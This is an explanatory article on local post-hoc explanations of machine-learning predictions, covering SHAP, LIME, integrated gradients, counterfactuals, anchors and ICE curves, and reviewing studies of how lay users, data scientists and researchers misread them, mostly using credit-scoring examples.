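# The gap between what users expect from model explanations and what complex functions can support

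## What does an explanation of a model's prediction consist of?

An explanation of a model's prediction is a short summary of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many models are too large for anyone to follow from input to output, so banks, hospitals and regulators have looked for summaries that a person can read. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing them. Most return something small, such as a list of numbers, a changed version of the input, a rule or a curve. People often draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support, and to judge those conclusions they first need to know what each method computes.

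Suppose a lender has trained a model on past loans. For each applicant, the model takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as income, existing debt and the number of missed payments, and returns a number f(x), such as a credit score. Applicants who score above a threshold get the loan. Most explanation methods treat the model only as a function, a rule f that turns an input into an output. They run after training, leave f unchanged, and look only at how its output varies with its input.

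Credit is a realistic example. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 firms that responded already used AI. Of those users, 81% applied some explainability method, and 64% used Shapley-based scores (discussed below as SHAP). The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so nobody can read it the way they would read a single tree.

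A lender could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For complex models, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed treating the explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original. The approximation usually covers one input at a time. A local post-hoc explanation is a summary, computed after training, of why the model gave its output for one input.

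An explanation addresses one case at a time because the same feature can affect different cases in opposite ways. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an early example, using a classifier trained to separate the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. Petal size mattered most for both of the others, but the model told *Iris setosa* apart by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. A ranking of features for the whole data set would put petal size at the top without showing this difference.

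### Scores for features

The most popular explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature one number for the prediction at hand. The simplest is the gradient, the list of the function's slopes at the case x:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the predicted probability as the explanation. The sign of each entry shows whether the prediction rises or falls when that feature increases infinitesimally, and the size shows how steeply. The method also needs a function that has slopes. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero at nearly every point, and the same is true of the boosted trees that lenders favour.

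LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) gets around this by working with outputs alone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it as follows. The program makes many variations of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It records the model's output for each variation z, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a linear model g that uses only a few features. The fitted weights are the explanation. In formula, LIME picks the g that minimises

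Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z′ records which parts of the case are present, D is a distance, σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is, and Ω penalises explanations with too many features. In one of their tests, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed it leaning on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues were careful to add that fidelity near one case does not imply fidelity elsewhere.

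Both methods look at the surroundings of the case, and there they can miss something obvious. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a function of one feature that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. Yet x clearly did something, because at x = 0 the output would have been 0. To credit the feature with that rise one has to compare the case with a reference input, which they called the baseline, x′. Their method, integrated gradients, computes

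IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

This amounts to averaging the slope for feature j along a straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplying the average by the change in that feature. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

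SHAP takes a different route to a similar end. It uses Shapley values, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features play the part of the players and the prediction is the payoff. Before anything can be divided, someone has to decide what the model would predict if it knew only some of the features, and the value function v(S) supplies that number: the average output when the features in the set S keep this applicant's values and the rest are unknown. The score of feature j is then

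φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over all sets S that leave j out. The factorials look worse than they are. They give the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. So one can picture an applicant's features being revealed one by one in random order. SHAP is the average jump in the expected prediction at the moment feature j appears. With 20 features there are already more than a million subsets, and software usually approximates.

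Whoever computes the explanation must choose how to fill in unknown features. Suppose an applicant has a high income and an unknown home value, and high earners tend to own expensive homes. The conditional value function, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], fills in the home value from applicants with the same income. The interventional one, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], fills it in from all applicants, so it can include combinations of income and home value that hardly exist. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent of each other. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) write in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that practitioners mainly use the interventional one because it is much easier to estimate.

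Integrated gradients and SHAP have a property in common that does a lot to make them attractive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, state it for a baseline in the general sense, a distribution μ of inputs against which the method compares the case. (Integrated gradients typically puts all of μ on one input, such as a black image; SHAP typically uses the training data.) An attribution method is complete if its scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline:

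φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)], X drawn from μ

If an applicant scores 620 and the average applicant 680, the SHAP scores must sum to −60. This requirement, called completeness, fixes the total but not how to split it, and the total depends on the baseline. If the lender instead compares the same applicant with approved applicants only, whose average is 720, the scores must sum to −100, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the population average and a blurred copy of the image, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The plain gradient needs no baseline, but its entries do not sum to any particular quantity.

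### Changed inputs, rules and curves

Not every explanation is a list of scores. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find such a statement for a desired output y′, they search for the input x′ that minimises

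λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d keeps the change small. Their suggested distance adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, and it tends to produce answers that alter only one or two things.

The choice of distance can greatly change which counterfactual the search returns. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, with race coded 0 for white and 1 for black. Under plain squared distance, the search returned a counterfactual in which one student's race was −0.3. With their weighted distance and race restricted to 0 or 1, the same student would have reached the average predicted grade if they had been white and scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. The change in race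 is evidence that the network used race, but Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Günther and colleagues distinguish two kinds of counterfactual that often share one name. A strong counterfactual is provably the nearest input with a different label, so every closer input is guaranteed to get the same label as the original input. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different label. Practical software runs a local search and returns weak counterfactuals.

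An anchor is a rule that covers the case, together with the share of covered cases that get the same label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced it partly to repair a weakness of their own LIME, whose users cannot tell how far from the case the weights still apply. For a rule A and inputs z drawn from some distribution of variations,

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

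coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

where f now stands for the label. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a set level, 0.95 in their experiments, and among those that do the algorithm prefers the one with the widest coverage. On a model of 400 boosted trees trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor was short: a FICO score (the standard US credit score) of 649 or less gives "bad loan". For a case between 649 and 699 the rule needed a second condition, a loan of $5,400 to $10,000, to give "good loan". About loans outside its conditions an anchor leaves the reader knowing nothing, and it is plain about where those conditions end.

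*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows the model's output for one case as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed, t ↦ f(t, x_rest). Averaging the curves of all cases gives the older partial dependence plot, which keeps less of the function. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the average was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, while the individual curves rose steeply for some cases and fell steeply for others.

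### The linear case

For one kind of function these methods fit together so well that a reader can hardly go wrong. Let the lender's model be

f(a, b) = 2a + 3b

where a is income and b is savings, on scales that put the average applicant at 0 on both. Our applicant stands at (1, 1) and scores 5.

The gradient is (2, 3). For SHAP, v is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only a is known, 3 when only b is known, and 5 when both are known. Feature a adds 2 − 0 = 2 when it comes first and 5 − 3 = 2 when it comes second, so its score is 2. The same arithmetic gives b a score of 3. Integrated gradients from the average applicant also gives 2 and 3. The scores add up to 5, as completeness requires.

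Raising income by one unit adds 2 to the score, and raising it by ten adds 20. We can also use the two numbers to calculate the score of another applicant at (−1, 2) without running the model, which gives 2·(−1) + 3·2 = 4. If approval takes 8 points, we can work out the first applicant's counterfactual by hand. Raising savings from 1 to 2 is enough, and is a smaller change than the 1.5 units of extra income that would have the same effect. Every applicant's ICE curve for income is a straight line with slope 2.

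The convenient numbers account for a little of this neatness. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the gap between its value and its average. If the average applicant had a = 1, the score for income would be 2 · (1 − 1) = 0, while the slope would still be 2. But a reader who knows the baseline can recover the slope by dividing the score by the gap, unless the gap is zero.

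The rest comes from linearity, which makes the slope the same everywhere and the effect of income independent of savings. Günther and colleagues note that only one linear function has a given output and gradient at a given point, so anyone who sees both knows the entire function. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their negative results because most attribution methods identify them correctly.

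It takes very little to break the spell. Consider

h(a, b) = 2a + 3b − 2a(a − 1)²

The extra term is zero at a = 0 and a = 1, and its slope is zero at a = 1. So h yields exactly the same explanations as f for our applicant when the average applicant is the single baseline.

| | f | h |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the applicant at (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient there | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
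| Output if the applicant's income rises to 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Output for another applicant, at (−1, 1) | 1 | 9 |

Under h, the raise in income lowers the applicant's score by two points, and a below-average income would give a far higher score than either of those incomes. Yet h is still a simple function, with only two features and no interaction between them, so the effect of income does not depend on savings. An ICE curve for income would show the difference between f and h, which the pair of scores cannot.

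This matters because attribution methods took their form from linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues start from practitioners' common habit of multiplying a linear model's coefficients by the feature values to debug a prediction, and describe gradients as the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. LIME fits a linear model outright. Lundberg and Lee define their whole class of methods by a linear formula. Someone who learned to read "income: +2" on a linear model has good reason to expect that number to show how the prediction would change with income and how the model treats income for other applicants. An attribution for a complex function looks the same but doesn't justify those expectations.

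### Explanations as statistics of functions

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats all of these outputs as statistics of a function. A statistic usually maps a large object, such as a data set, to something small, such as its mean. An explanation does the same to a function. The paper defines a statistic of a function as a map that takes the function f, a distribution of inputs and a point x, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP scores, the gradient and the nearest counterfactual all fit this definition, as do things nobody calls explanations, such as a model's error rate or a measure of its fairness.

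On this view, computing an explanation does not establish what it can be used for. Bordt and colleagues propose that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactuals meet this test because they formalise the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", though only a strong counterfactual identifies the smallest change needed. Anchors also meet it because they capture the idea that similar cases should get the same label. It is also clear that neither kind of explanation applies to every other applicant.

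Feature attributions fail to settle which features were important to a prediction, because different methods give very different answers for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues argue that the methods therefore cannot all be formalising the same concept.

A uniqueness theorem is not enough to justify using SHAP to explain a loan decision. Bordt and colleagues accept that one can justify a formalisation by listing the properties it ought to have and proving that only one candidate has them all. Lundberg and Lee proved something of this kind: SHAP is the only additive attribution that satisfies their three conditions, one of which is that the scores add up to the prediction. But Sundararajan and colleagues have a uniqueness theorem for a different method, integrated gradients. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns the whole output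 to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer either result. Each theorem shows what follows from its conditions, but neither shows that the conditions capture what an applicant means by "important". A SHAP score is exactly the average jump in the output when a feature is added, taken over random orderings of the features. It is hard to think of a question about a loan that this average answers.

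People can misuse a statistic even when its interpretation is clear. The p-value is the probability of observing data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis is true. Students learn this definition in their first statistics course, yet scientists still regularly mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect worse misuse of statistics that have no agreed interpretation, and the literature they survey supports this. They cite users who take a score of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant, and others who think attributions reveal causes in the real world.

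## What do people read into explanations, and why?

Someone who takes a score of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant is assuming something about what the score means. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked for such assumptions by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. They spent 70 to 90 minutes with each person.

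The model in the interviews was a small neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit using six features, including the applicant's on-time payment rate and number of loans. It gave one applicant, called Alex, a score of 31. Participants saw three explanations of that score in turn: SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. After two minutes with each, they answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they had reached each answer.

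No single explanation could answer all four questions. In the table, "yes" means the explanation supports an answer. Where it doesn't, the number shows how many of the nine participants still reached one by relying on their own assumption.

| Question | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No (7) | No (9) |
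| Did the current value of a given feature help or hurt? | Yes | No (4) | No (6) |
| Would a higher value of that feature raise or lower the score? | No (4) | No (1) | Yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | No (3) | Yes | Yes |

Participants generally read the explanations correctly. All nine could rank the features by SHAP score and understood that Alex would have to make every change in the counterfactual together. But when a question went beyond the explanation, they rarely concluded that they lacked the information to answer it. One participant reasoned from the SHAP scores that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". SHAP scores don't support this inference. Under the function h in the previous section, income had a score of +2, but more income lowered the output.

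Seven participants treated the features in the counterfactual as the most important for the original score. But a counterfactual can leave out a feature that strongly affects the score if a smaller change to another feature is enough to change the outcome. With the ICE curves, all nine participants ranked the features by the slope or shape of the curves. One said the on-time payment rate had affected the result the most because its curve was the steepest. But a curve can be steep far from Alex's value, and it has no baseline for measuring how much his current value contributed.

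Some of the "yes" entries slightly overstate what the explanations can do. SHAP scores answer the question about the biggest impact only if "impact" means whatever SHAP measures. The entry for ICE curves and the target of 50 has a similar problem. All nine participants planned to reach 50 by adding up the effects of several changes, each read from its own curve. Each curve holds the other features at Alex's current values, so the sum is reliable only if the features he changes don't interact.

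These errors persisted even when people had the missing information. In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations on one dashboard, so the answer to every question was somewhere on the screen. They tended to pick the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, then saw that the SHAP scores seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and kept reading importance from the curves. The interviewers also asked participants to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. All nine assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other people.

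In the last stage, participants asked a chatbot their questions. A language model matched each question to a suitable explanation method, and a program ran that method on the credit model. But the chatbot didn't tell participants why the earlier explanation couldn't answer their questions. One participant noticed that the ranking of features for all applicants differed from Alex's and found this "very confusing". Another read about feature importance and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

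The study is too small to show how common each mistake is. Xuan and colleagues stopped recruiting after nine people because the answers had begun to repeat. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so nobody started with the dashboard, and someone who saw all three explanations from the start might do better. The interviewer's questions may also have suggested to participants that each question had an answer.

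### Confident mistakes

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an earlier study by an overlapping team (Xuan, Small and colleagues), addressed that last problem by letting participants answer "cannot infer from the explanation", as well as "true" or "false", for every statement about an explanation. Of the 200 participants, all in the UK, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms.

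The models in this study used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole, a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and a display of the complete model. Each explanation came with one statement that it gave enough information to judge and one that it did not. For example, a participant looking at the bar chart might have to judge whether raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows only how much the model relies on each feature, so participants cannot tell from it whether a change would raise or lower the prediction.

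When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. When the explanation left this open, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements each person saw, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. Even if all of those choices had been correct, participants would have recognised fewer than half of the open statements.

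Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had read too much into an explanation. When the explanation settled a statement, people who judged it correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. But when the explanation left the statement open, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and the complete model, but not for the other two. Participants who did well on the settled statements didn't do noticeably better on the open ones.

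Explanations of complex models are often approximations, so a reader might go wrong because the explanation misdescribes the model. Xuan and colleagues ruled this out by using only logistic regression and a small decision tree, which are simple enough to explain exactly. The explanations were perfectly faithful, meaning they agreed fully with what the models computed, but people still misread them.

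The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the explanations people understand best also mislead them most, but the evidence for this is thinner. People did recognise the limits of the counterfactual more often than those of the bar chart or the map, both of which they found easier to understand. But the complete model was hard to understand and misled people too. In the regression analysis, neither the bar chart nor the map was significantly worse than the complete model on open statements. Each participant also saw only one open statement per explanation, so part of the difference between explanations may come from the wording of the statements.

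People can also be wrong about how much they have learned. They often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, and then lower their estimate. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002, and other researchers have since found it in people's understanding of bicycles, voting and mental disorders. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether it also occurs with SHAP explanations.

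The study used a spreadsheet of loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees). The colour of each cell showed its SHAP score, red if the feature raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Users could load other loan requests and try out hypothetical ones. Forty people took part with a moderator, and another 107 took part alone online. They explored the spreadsheet, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. At each stage they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

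In the online group, people's average rating of their own understanding was 4.3 before they saw any SHAP scores, 4.8 with the scores, and 3.6 once they knew their results. Between exploring the spreadsheet and the end of the study, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their rating. On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, while guessing would have given 1.86. So people had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought.

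A bad test result would lower almost anyone's opinion of their own understanding, and the study had no group that took the same test without SHAP scores. It therefore can't show that SHAP causes more overconfidence than another display would. Better evidence of the illusion comes from the step before the test, when participants had to write down how the model worked. After doing so, 48% of the moderated group lowered their rating of their own understanding. Only 25% of the online group did, and that group's average hardly changed. Chromik and colleagues suggest that the online participants thought less hard about the task. The online group spent less than four minutes exploring the spreadsheet, while the moderated group spent almost ten.

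### Data scientists and researchers

Training in machine learning may not stop people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each received census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two tools for understanding the model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect each one on its own.

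The researchers had planted problems in the data and the tasks. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, as someone might when carelessly filling in missing values. The model then predicted high incomes for people aged 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd, and one who saw the peak at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

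Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw doctored explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others were, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model. Roughly two thirds of all respondents rated the model ready for deployment.

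Neither of these studies shows whether the specialists would have done better with no explanations at all. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024) with 119 machine-learning practitioners. All answered five multiple-choice questions about a model of income, such as which change would move a person into the high-income group. One group had the data, the model and the usual programming tools. The other four groups also had charts from SHAP or a GAM, or an interactive program that included such charts.

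The group without explanation tools answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% for the group with SHAP and between 41% and 44% for the groups with other tools. People without the tools spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while every other group spent less than five on average. Those without the tools were also much more likely to write their own code and read the documentation. The interactive programs, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, produced no better answers and took more effort to use.

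The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers wrote the questions. Some wrong answers matched the most prominent features of the charts, and the group without tools was less exposed to those charts. With different questions, the tools might do less harm or even help. But charts of real models can also have prominent features that mislead, and practitioners who stopped after a few minutes were unlikely to recognize them as misleading.

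According to Xuan and colleagues, Dennis Collaris and colleagues found that data scientists' expectations of feature attributions often conflicted with the methods' assumptions. Chromik and colleagues describe an earlier case study on fraud detection, in which Collaris, Leo Vink and Jarke van Wijk observed that users didn't question whether an explanation was valid, even when the researchers provoked them to.

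The same kind of error has reached published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, selected from more than 700 that cited either method. Of the 150, 42% clearly used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, and so about customers, hotels or markets, rather than only about the model. Another 15% were ambiguous. Of the papers that clearly made this error, 76% had appeared in what the study counted as top journals. The share for the whole sample was similar (109 of 150), so peer review at the better journals doesn't seem to have filtered the error out.

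A typical paper of this kind states that a feature has a positive impact on the outcome because its SHAP score is positive. One that Ragodos and colleagues cite used SHAP to infer what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and concluded that managers should plan their services accordingly. But SHAP scores describe a model. They would describe hotel guests as well only if the model captured the real relationship and the scores measured the effect the manager cares about.

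Ragodos and colleagues show how both conditions can fail, using invented loan data for which they wrote the approval rule. The rule was linear apart from some random noise, and a neural network trained on the data reached 86% accuracy. They computed SHAP scores for an approved applicant called John, who was married. Marriage slightly improves an applicant's chances under the true rule, but it had the most negative SHAP score of all John's features. Exact SHAP scores for a network that had learned the rule exactly would include a small positive score for marriage, so the error must come from the network or from the approximation used to compute the scores.

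The ranking was also wrong. Credit score has the largest weight in the rule, but John's record of late payments got the highest SHAP score. This is at least partly because a SHAP score depends on how far a feature's value is from its average. John had no late payments in the past two years, while the average applicant had about 12. The ranking may be useful for understanding John's case, but it would mislead a bank that wants to know what matters most for approvals in general.

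### Where the expectations come from

Many of these errors begin with something the explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues call an explanation leaky if readers need to know details it omits to tell whether a conclusion follows. The term comes from software development, where an abstraction is leaky if programmers have to understand the details it was meant to hide.

An ICE curve can be adequate for one question and leaky for another. A reader who wants to know whether a better payment record would raise Alex's score can read the curve correctly without thinking about how the program drew it. But ranking the features requires thinking about how the curve was drawn, because only that reveals that it doesn't measure how much the current value contributed. Xuan and colleagues distinguish leakiness from limited scope in the same way. Every explanation has a limited scope, meaning it can answer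 only some questions correctly. It becomes leaky when someone asks a question outside that scope and has no way of noticing.

This cause lies with the explanation and the people who design it. The interviews are evidence for it, because participants could usually state the assumption they had used to fill the gap. A later online study with 316 people adds some experimental support. Participants recognised unsupported conclusions more often after a chatbot had told them what the explanation couldn't show. But hidden details can't be the only cause. The data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed had a printed tutorial with an overview of the mathematics and a guide to the charts, yet few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

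People also don't have to fill a gap in an explanation. Alex's interviewers would have accepted "I can't tell from this", and the study with 200 people printed it as one of the answers. Few people chose it, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the gap, and the illusion of explanatory depth could explain why. Rozenblit and Keil traced the illusion partly to people confusing labels with mechanisms. Someone who can name the parts of a complicated thing easily feels that they know how the parts work together. Chromik and colleagues argue that SHAP invites this confusion. It gives every feature a name, a direction and a size, but includes the interactions between features in those scores without showing them separately. The illusion also arises because there is no obvious point at which one's understanding of a complex system is complete. People know whether they can name the capital of France,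 but they have no such test for whether they understand a random forest.

People also tend to stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Kaur and colleagues tested this in their 2024 experiment, having classified the possible answers beforehand as accurate, plausible (possibly but not necessarily correct) or wrong. Participants without explanation tools gave a plausible answer 49 times out of 125, and those with SHAP did so 69 times. This result and the shorter working times are the best evidence for any cause on the reader's side, because Kaur and colleagues assigned people to different conditions and compared them. The result also fits the illusion of depth, since people who believe they already understand a model have little reason to spend another 15 minutes on it.

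Both tendencies belong to the reader, and knowledge doesn't do much to remove them. In the study with 200 people, those with more education recognised open statements slightly more often, but familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. (Hardly anyone in that study had more than a little, so this is weak evidence by itself. The results with professionals are more telling.)

Readers who miss the gap fill it with an assumption, very often one that would be true of a linear model. With a function such as 2a + 3b, everyone's ICE curves have the same slopes, the effects of separate changes add up, and no effect changes direction. Participants in the interviews made all of these assumptions. So did some of those who used the spreadsheet of loan requests. They expected the effect of a feature such as the number of dependants to run in one direction, and when it didn't, they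 called the model's behaviour "illogical".

Researchers may have learned these habits from linear models. Business researchers have long used ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way of fitting a linear model, and they know how to report from its coefficients that one variable has a positive effect or that another matters more. Ragodos and colleagues found the same phrases attached to SHAP scores, and one of the papers they cite recommends a machine-learning model combined with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS". This explanation seems less likely for the interview participants, who had no formal training in machine learning. They probably brought along an ordinary expectation that if some of a thing helps, more of it helps more. None of these studies compared people who had worked with linear models with people who hadn't, so how much that experience contributes remains a guess.

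The word "explanation" also brings assumptions with it. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call it a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that carries several meanings at once. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible. All three would ask for an explanation, but an answer that satisfies one would be of little use to the others. Gilpin and colleagues add that AI researchers switch between the technical and everyday senses of the word when they promote their work.

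"Importance" is just as ambiguous. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) draws two distinctions that the word blurs. A feature can be important for one case or for all cases, and to a model or in the world. A lender who asks why the model rejected one applicant and a geneticist who uses a model to find genes that influence a disease both ask for feature importance, but a score that works well for the lender may not suit the geneticist.

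Each of these ambiguities matches an error that people made. The participant whom the chatbot confused had seen two rankings, one for Alex and one for all applicants, and expected them to agree because both were rankings of importance. The business researchers assumed that what was important to a model was also important to customers. These matches suggest that the word caused the errors but don't prove it, since people might have made the same errors if the chart had a different title. Responsibility is also harder to assign here than with the other causes, because readers supply the everyday meaning but the designers of the methods chose the words.

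Gilpin and colleagues cite a related 1978 study by Langer, which found that people accept an empty reason as long as it has the grammatical form of a reason. If that carries over to charts, users' satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that they learned anything from it.

Finally, researchers made large promises when they introduced these methods. Ribeiro and colleagues subtitled their paper on LIME *Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. This is accurate in the sense that LIME produces weights for any classifier. But someone who reads the subtitle in the ordinary way will expect to understand any classifier's predictions afterwards, and LIME's ability to run on every model doesn't tell us how much its output reveals about each one.

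The evidence that such promises shape people's expectations is indirect. Several of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' first study trusted their tool because it was popular and publicly available. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that the tool displayed them for a reason. Another reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right". These participants relied on a method's reputation instead of understanding it. It is harder to say whether a more modest reputation would have made them more careful, because none of these experiments varied how a method's makers promoted it.

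## What is lost when a function is reduced to one number per feature?

SHAP discards most of the information it uses, and readers can't recover it from the scores. To score d features, SHAP uses the value function v(S), the expected output given only the features in S, for every subset S. There are 2ᵈ subsets but only d scores, so with 10 features, SHAP reduces 1,024 values to 10 scores. Very different functions can therefore get the same scores, even with only two features.

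Suppose a lender looks at whether an applicant has a steady job (a) and a clean payment record (b). Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Our applicant has both, and the baseline is a person who has neither. Here are three models the lender might use:

AND: f(a, b) = ab

OR: f(a, b) = a + b − ab

Average: f(a, b) = (a + b)/2

The first function outputs 1 only when both features are present, the second outputs 1 when at least one is present, and the third adds 0.5 for each feature present. All three output 1 for our applicant and 0 for the baseline.

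To find the job's SHAP score, we add the two features in both possible orders and take the mean of what the job adds. Under AND, the job adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Under OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, because the payment record has already brought the output to 1. Under the average, it adds ½ in either order. The job's score is therefore ½ in all three models, and so is the payment record's.

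| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP scores | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Output if the applicant loses the job | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gradient at the applicant | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

A score of ½ for the job is only an average. Losing the job would reduce the model's output to zero under AND and leave it unchanged under OR, but an applicant who sees the ½ will probably expect the output to drop by half a point.

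The algebra shows where the difference went. When v is 0 for neither feature and 1 for both, the score of a is

φₐ = ½ + ½ · (v(a) − v(b))

so the scores depend only on the gap between v(a) and v(b). Under AND both values are 0, and under OR both are 1, but the gap is 0 in each case. What SHAP has lost is the interaction, the way the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other.

The last row of the table treats the three formulas as smooth functions and gives their slopes at (1, 1). This gradient differs across the three models. It even equals the drop in output from losing the job, but only because each formula is linear in each feature taken separately. Under OR, the gradient is zero for both features, although an applicant with neither would get an output of 0 instead of 1. SHAP does capture that difference. For the AND model, the gradient is (1, 1) and the SHAP values are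 (½, ½). Both are correct, because the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one feature, while SHAP divides the difference in output between the applicant and the baseline among the features.

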